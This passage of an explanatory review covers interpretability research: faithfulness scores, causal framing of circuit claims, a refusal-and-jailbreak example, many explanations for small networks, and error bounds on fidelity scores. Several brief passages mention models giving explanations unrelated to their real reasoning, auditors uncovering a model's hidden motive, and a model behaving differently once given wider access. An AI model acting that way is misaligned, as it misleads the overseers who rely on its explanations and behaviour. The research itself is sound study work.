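| Whether a sentence makes sense | −0.06, 0.44 | 0.24, 0.40 | 0.39, 0.51 |

Instruction training raised the score in all nine comparisons, whereas Siegel and colleagues had found no clear benefit across many more models. The two scores measure different things, and even similar tests can disagree. On the last task, for example, the smallest model without instruction training scored 0.82 on CC-SHAP and −0.06 on Causal Faithfulness.

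Yeo and colleagues prefer patching to Shapley values partly because patching ranked the replaced words above the others in nearly 95% of cases, much more often than Shapley values did. But the inputs to the two runs differ only in those words, so patching is almost certain to find them important. The method is also slow, needs replacements of the same length in tokens, and cannot measure the importance of words that come before the replaced ones.

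The more serious problem is that the score doesn't account for what the explanation claims. It measures whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same internal states, but a false explanation can depend on the same states as a true one. A model might judge "He drank the chair" by how rarely "drank" and "chair" occur together, then explain that chairs are solid. Both the answer and the explanation would depend on "chair", so the score could be high. Researchers could test for this by comparing the scores of the model's explanation and a false one that uses nearly the same words, as Zaman and Srivastava did with Rihanna's occupation.

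## The proposal to treat interpretability claims as causal claims

Researchers can agree on what an intervention did to a model and still disagree about what it showed. Makelov and colleagues disagreed with the developers of DAS about what successful patches revealed about the mechanism. The name-completion circuit scored 87% or well over 100%, depending on how researchers ablated the rest of GPT-2 Small. One proposed remedy, drawn from causal inference, is for researchers to state exactly which quantity they are measuring, under which interventions, and which other explanations would give the same result.

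### Early versions of the idea

Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, argued that a science is defined by its questions, not its tools. Astrophysicists, for example, study what stars are made of, whichever instruments they use. The paper sorted questions about models into Pearl's three levels: association (which features matter most for a prediction?), intervention (what happens if someone forces a feature to a value that never occurs in the data?) and counterfactuals (how would the output have differed without some feature?).

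They also sketched a three-step procedure but did not test it. The first step keeps the features that correlate strongly with the output, the second uses causal modelling to find the real causes among them, and the third answers counterfactual questions about those causes. But the first step can discard causes. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 (the XOR function), and the inputs are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Neither input correlates with the output, so the first step would discard both, even though flipping either one always flips the output.

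Mediation analysis, another early approach, measures how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. In the loan model, moving an applicant out of a favoured postcode turns an approval into a refusal. To find out how much of this effect passes through h2, an auditor keeps the original postcode but sets h2 to the value it would have had after the move. The model refuses the loan, so the whole effect passes through h2. Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis in 2020 to trace gender bias through the layers of transformers. According to Asiaee, activation patching, path patching and causal tracing build on the same logic.

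### What a claim should state

In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify three things:

- The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it without error.
- The intervention class is the set of manipulations that the claim covers.
- The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart.

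An estimand is identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. An auditor of the loan model who has only records of incomes and decisions can identify the approval rate among people with high incomes, but not the effect of changing someone's income.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two ways a claim can go beyond its evidence. The evidence may come from too low a level, as when someone uses a correlation to support a claim about an intervention. Or it may come from the right level but be consistent with more than one answer.

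### The refusal example

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the three levels with a model that refuses some harmful requests. Here *h* is the model's internal state at one layer, and *y* is 1 if the model refuses.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does *h* predict refusal? | One can read from this layer whether the model will refuse | The layer computes refusal |
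| Intervention | Does replacing *h* change how often the model refuses? | Changing *h* changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with one particular jailbreak. Which change to *h* would have made it refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

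The first question is whether P(*y* | *h*) differs from P(*y*). They could differ because an earlier layer encodes something else, such as the presence of violent words, that affects both *h* and the decision to refuse. The second is whether P(*y* | do(*h* := *h′*)) differs from the model's usual refusal rate. A common cause in an earlier layer can't explain that difference. But the model may also refuse through other mechanisms, and the replacement may change several concepts at once.

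Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic about the third level, counterfactual claims. They consider these claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, because one must first infer the hidden factors behind the observed run and then hold them fixed. But researchers can rerun a network on the same input, so anyone who saved the jailbreak prompt can change *h* and see whether the model refuses. Joshi and colleagues also count the question of whether a component was necessary for a particular output as counterfactual. Their formula sets the component to zero on one prompt and compares the outputs, which is an ordinary ablation.

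Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful, a researcher needs to know which change to *h* amounts to recognizing harm.

### How often wording outruns evidence

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main classifications, and the researchers checked their consistency with seven language models. In 53.5% of cases, readers could read the wording as a stronger claim than the method supported. The models agreed moderately on the size of the gap (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

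The figure depends partly on how Joshi and colleagues classified common phrases. They counted "encodes" as a claim at the counterfactual level, although many researchers use the word for anything a probe can read. They did the same with "the circuit", because the phrase implies that there is only one. Yet they say elsewhere that uniqueness is not a matter of level, since evidence of the right kind can still fit several circuits. When they excused such conventional phrases, the share fell to 47%. They also ignored hedges such as "may encode". They warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

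### Recovering concepts from activations

Joshi and colleagues want interpretability to draw on causal representation learning, which studies when hidden variables can be recovered from data. This field assumes that variables *c*, such as a text's topic and sentiment, produce the observed data *x* through an unknown process *g*. The aim is to recover *c* by reversing *g*, apart from harmless differences in order and scale.

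A good reconstruction is not enough. Suppose an encoder *r* turns *x* into a few coordinates and a decoder *q* turns them back. For any reversible function *a*,

*q*(*a*(*a*⁻¹(*r*(*x*)))) = *q*(*r*(*x*))

so one can mix the coordinates with *a*⁻¹, undo the mixing in the decoder and get exactly the same reconstruction. One solution might have separate coordinates for speech and music, while another blends them. The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder favours some solutions over others, but several may still score about equally well.

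Variation in the data can determine the choice of axes. The sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. Suppose some pairs differ only in sentiment, a shift of (1, 0), and others only in topic, a shift of (0, 1). Each shift has one non-zero number if the two concepts have separate axes, but two if the axes are rotated, so a method that selects sparse descriptions will separate the concepts. But if sentiment and topic always change together, as (1, 1), one number on a single mixed axis can describe every shift, and the method will find that mixture instead.

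Even a perfect result of this kind doesn't show that the model uses the concepts. Showing that requires an intervention. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about how the data vary, and nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check the result against. Joshi and colleagues therefore describe identifiability as relative to the interactions available. For example, a magnetized iron filing and an unmagnetized one look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet.

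### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The number of explanations that fit can be very large. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports experiments on networks small enough for Méloux and colleagues to list the candidate explanations by computer. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. Simple logic gates can produce XOR in several ways, including

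(*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)

(*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)

A mechanistic explanation has to say which method the network uses and where it computes each step.

Méloux and colleagues first worked from the network to an algorithm. They tried every possible circuit, removing everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, so that its activations separated cleanly into the gate's 0s and 1s. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or about 45,500 in total.

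They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent their steps. They found 159 alignments with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. Sutter and colleagues' theorem relied on unrestricted maps, but these alignments matched each step to a group of ordinary neurons. So even simple maps don't guarantee a unique answer.

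These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places as two conflicting explanations, but a network may hold the same value in two successive layers, and both locations would then be correct. The conflict is more serious when two different algorithms both have perfect scores.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of labelled circuits rising from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so large models that perform many tasks might be less ambiguous than this trend suggests. Méloux and colleagues couldn't test this directly because listing every circuit in a large network is infeasible. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in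 the last few layers alone.

Further experiments might distinguish between some of the rival explanations. Interchange interventions replace the values of a whole group of neurons at once, using only values that real inputs produce. A researcher could instead change the neurons in a group one at a time, although this might put the network in states it never normally reaches.

### Putting an error bound on the score

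Even a precisely defined score can be wrong by chance. Researchers often report a single average from a few thousand runs, and they may have checked the results along the way or looked for failures. Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), which Asiaee proposed in July 2026, defines the score as

θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

Here D is a declared distribution of inputs, Π is a declared distribution of interventions, and Y is the result of one run, scored between 0 and 1. For example, Y could be 1 if an explanation correctly predicts the output after a swap and 0 otherwise. θ is then the interchange intervention accuracy.

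If the researcher fixes the number of runs *n* in advance, the measured average has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

of θ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. A margin of ±0.05 therefore requires 3.69 / (2 × 0.05²), or 738 runs. A margin of ±0.01 requires 25 times as many, or about 18,400.

This bound does not hold if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. CIF's simplest solution divides the 5% risk of error among all possible checks. The check after *n* runs gets a share of 6 × 0.05 / (π²*n*²), and these shares never add up to more than 0.05, however long the experiment continues. The margin after 738 runs is then about ±0.11, and a margin of ±0.05 takes 4,172 runs.

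A second method needs far fewer runs when the results vary little. To show that an explanation's accuracy is above 90%, a researcher can imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets before each run that the explanation will succeed, at odds that would be fair if the accuracy were exactly 90%. If the accuracy is 90% or lower, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so reaching it is good evidence that the accuracy is higher, however many runs it takes. If the explanation is right every time, the largest bet that Asiaee allows increases the money by 5% per run, and the gambler reaches 20 dollars in 62 runs. CIF starts with smaller bets and takes 64 runs, compared with 889 for the simpler method.

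CIF also lets researchers test likely failures more often, as long as they correct for the oversampling. If a type of swap makes up 1% of Π but 5% of the tests, each of those tests counts a fifth as much. In Asiaee's trials, this was slower than ordinary sampling. Showing that a poor explanation's accuracy was below 70% took a median of 118 runs, against 88 with ordinary sampling, and certifying a good one took about three times as long.

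### What CIF found

Asiaee tested CIF on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The "explanations" were smaller versions of the network, with one hidden layer cut from 512 units to, for example, 256. Each test took two images and copied a random selection of the remaining units' activations from one run to the other, in both the original and the smaller network. The score is the share of tests in which the two networks then gave the same answer.

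| How the layer was cut to 256 units | Score, each unit swapped with 50% probability | Score, each unit swapped with 10% probability | Runs to certify at least 90%, at 10% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activations vary most | 69% | 99% | 64 |
| Merge units | 56% | 98% | 93 |
| Remove units at random | 52% | 95% | 249 |

The same smaller network scored 69% or 99%, depending on how many units each test swapped. Neither figure is its true accuracy, so researchers need to state which interventions a claim covers. With the milder swaps, even a network missing a random half of the layer's units received a certificate of at least 90% accuracy, so a certificate doesn't show that someone chose the right units.

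For the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, Asiaee restored the normal activations of 3 to 13 heads while the model ran on an altered sentence. Each circuit recovered an average of 96% to 97% of the normal logit difference. After 2,000 runs, the betting method's margin was about half a percentage point, compared with seven points for the simpler method.

The three-head circuit did almost as well as the 13-head one, but this does not show that the other heads are unnecessary. The three were Name Movers, which write the answer late in the computation, so their normal activations already contain whatever earlier heads passed to them. The score also caps recovery at 100%, which hides the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found.

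Asiaee acknowledges that CIF can't determine whether a score measures the right thing. It reduces uncertainty about the value of an estimand, but it doesn't show which estimand would answer the researchers' question or whether the explanation captures the real causal structure.

### The requirements applied to a published claim

These proposals lead to a short list of what researchers should state when they publish a claim. The table applies the list to Wang and colleagues' claim that a circuit of 26 attention heads completes names in GPT-2 Small.

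| What to state | The name-completion circuit |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The average logit difference with only the circuit's heads working normally, as a share of the full model's |
| Inputs | Sentences from fixed templates, with two names, one of them repeated |
| Interventions | Setting every other head to its average over three-name sentences, with the MLP layers left running |
| Result and uncertainty | 87% on average, but scores vary widely between prompts and depend strongly on the type of ablation |
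| Rivals not excluded | A 13-head circuit whose average was closer to the full model's |
| Known gaps | For some sets of heads, removing them from both the circuit and the model had very different effects |

One could then restate the claim like this: "On these template sentences, the 26 heads preserve 87% of the average logit difference when every other head's output is held at its average over three-name sentences. A smaller circuit does at least as well on this measure, and the 26 heads leave out something that matters when parts of the circuit are removed."

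That is less striking than saying that researchers have found the circuit, but it is easier to check. Wang and colleagues had already reported most of this, including the results that counted against them. The table covers only the circuit's overall performance. Their account of what each group of heads does would need its own estimands, such as how much reversing the position signal changes the answer.

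### The pragmatic alternative

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed a different standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would help with an important goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. Better scores on internal measures, such as reconstruction error or how well a caption predicts a feature's activations, would not count as progress.

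There is good evidence for this view. Natural language autoencoders with very similar reconstruction scores differed greatly in how often their claims were true, and GPT-4's highly rated neuron descriptions were little help in choosing which neurons to change. In both cases, a practical test would have been more informative than the internal score. A natural language autoencoder also helped automated auditors discover a model's hidden motive, which is useful even if nobody knows which of its descriptions were causally faithful.

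The causal approach may also require more certainty than anyone can have. A network with six hidden neurons had thousands of explanations, and guarantees from causal representation learning depend on assumptions that are hard to check in a language model. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network also allow the same predictions and control, a pragmatist has little reason to choose between them.

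Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. Researchers therefore need to rule out explanations that would succeed on the test task but fail at the real goal. For example, a bank that used applicants' incomes to predict the loan model's decisions would predict them well until it expanded to a city where income and postcode are unrelated. Joshi and colleagues cite a similar failure in probes based on sparse autoencoder features, which did badly when the type of input changed.

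A pragmatist could answer that the bank should have tested its method in several cities. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing partly solves the problem. They believe their framework can also indicate which changes are likely to cause failures, but they have not yet tested whether it predicts failures in advance.

The two approaches are often compatible. Internal scores are not sufficient evidence under either, and a pragmatic result is easy to state in causal terms, with the method's success rate on a declared set of tasks as the estimand. CIF can put an error bound on that rate.

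The difference matters most when researchers can't test the situation they care about. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model will behave differently once it has access to systems that no test can safely include. A pragmatist has to rely on success in similar but safer tasks. Joshi and colleagues would also want to know which mechanism produced that success and what would have to stay the same for it to work again. Their account of the mechanism is a better basis for prediction if it is correct, but the evidence for it comes from the same tasks.

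The two sides also differ on whether an explanation has to be true. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, whose highlighting had nothing to do with how the model decided, would pass a pragmatic test of whether users know when to trust the model. But it would not help an engineer find out why the model makes mistakes.
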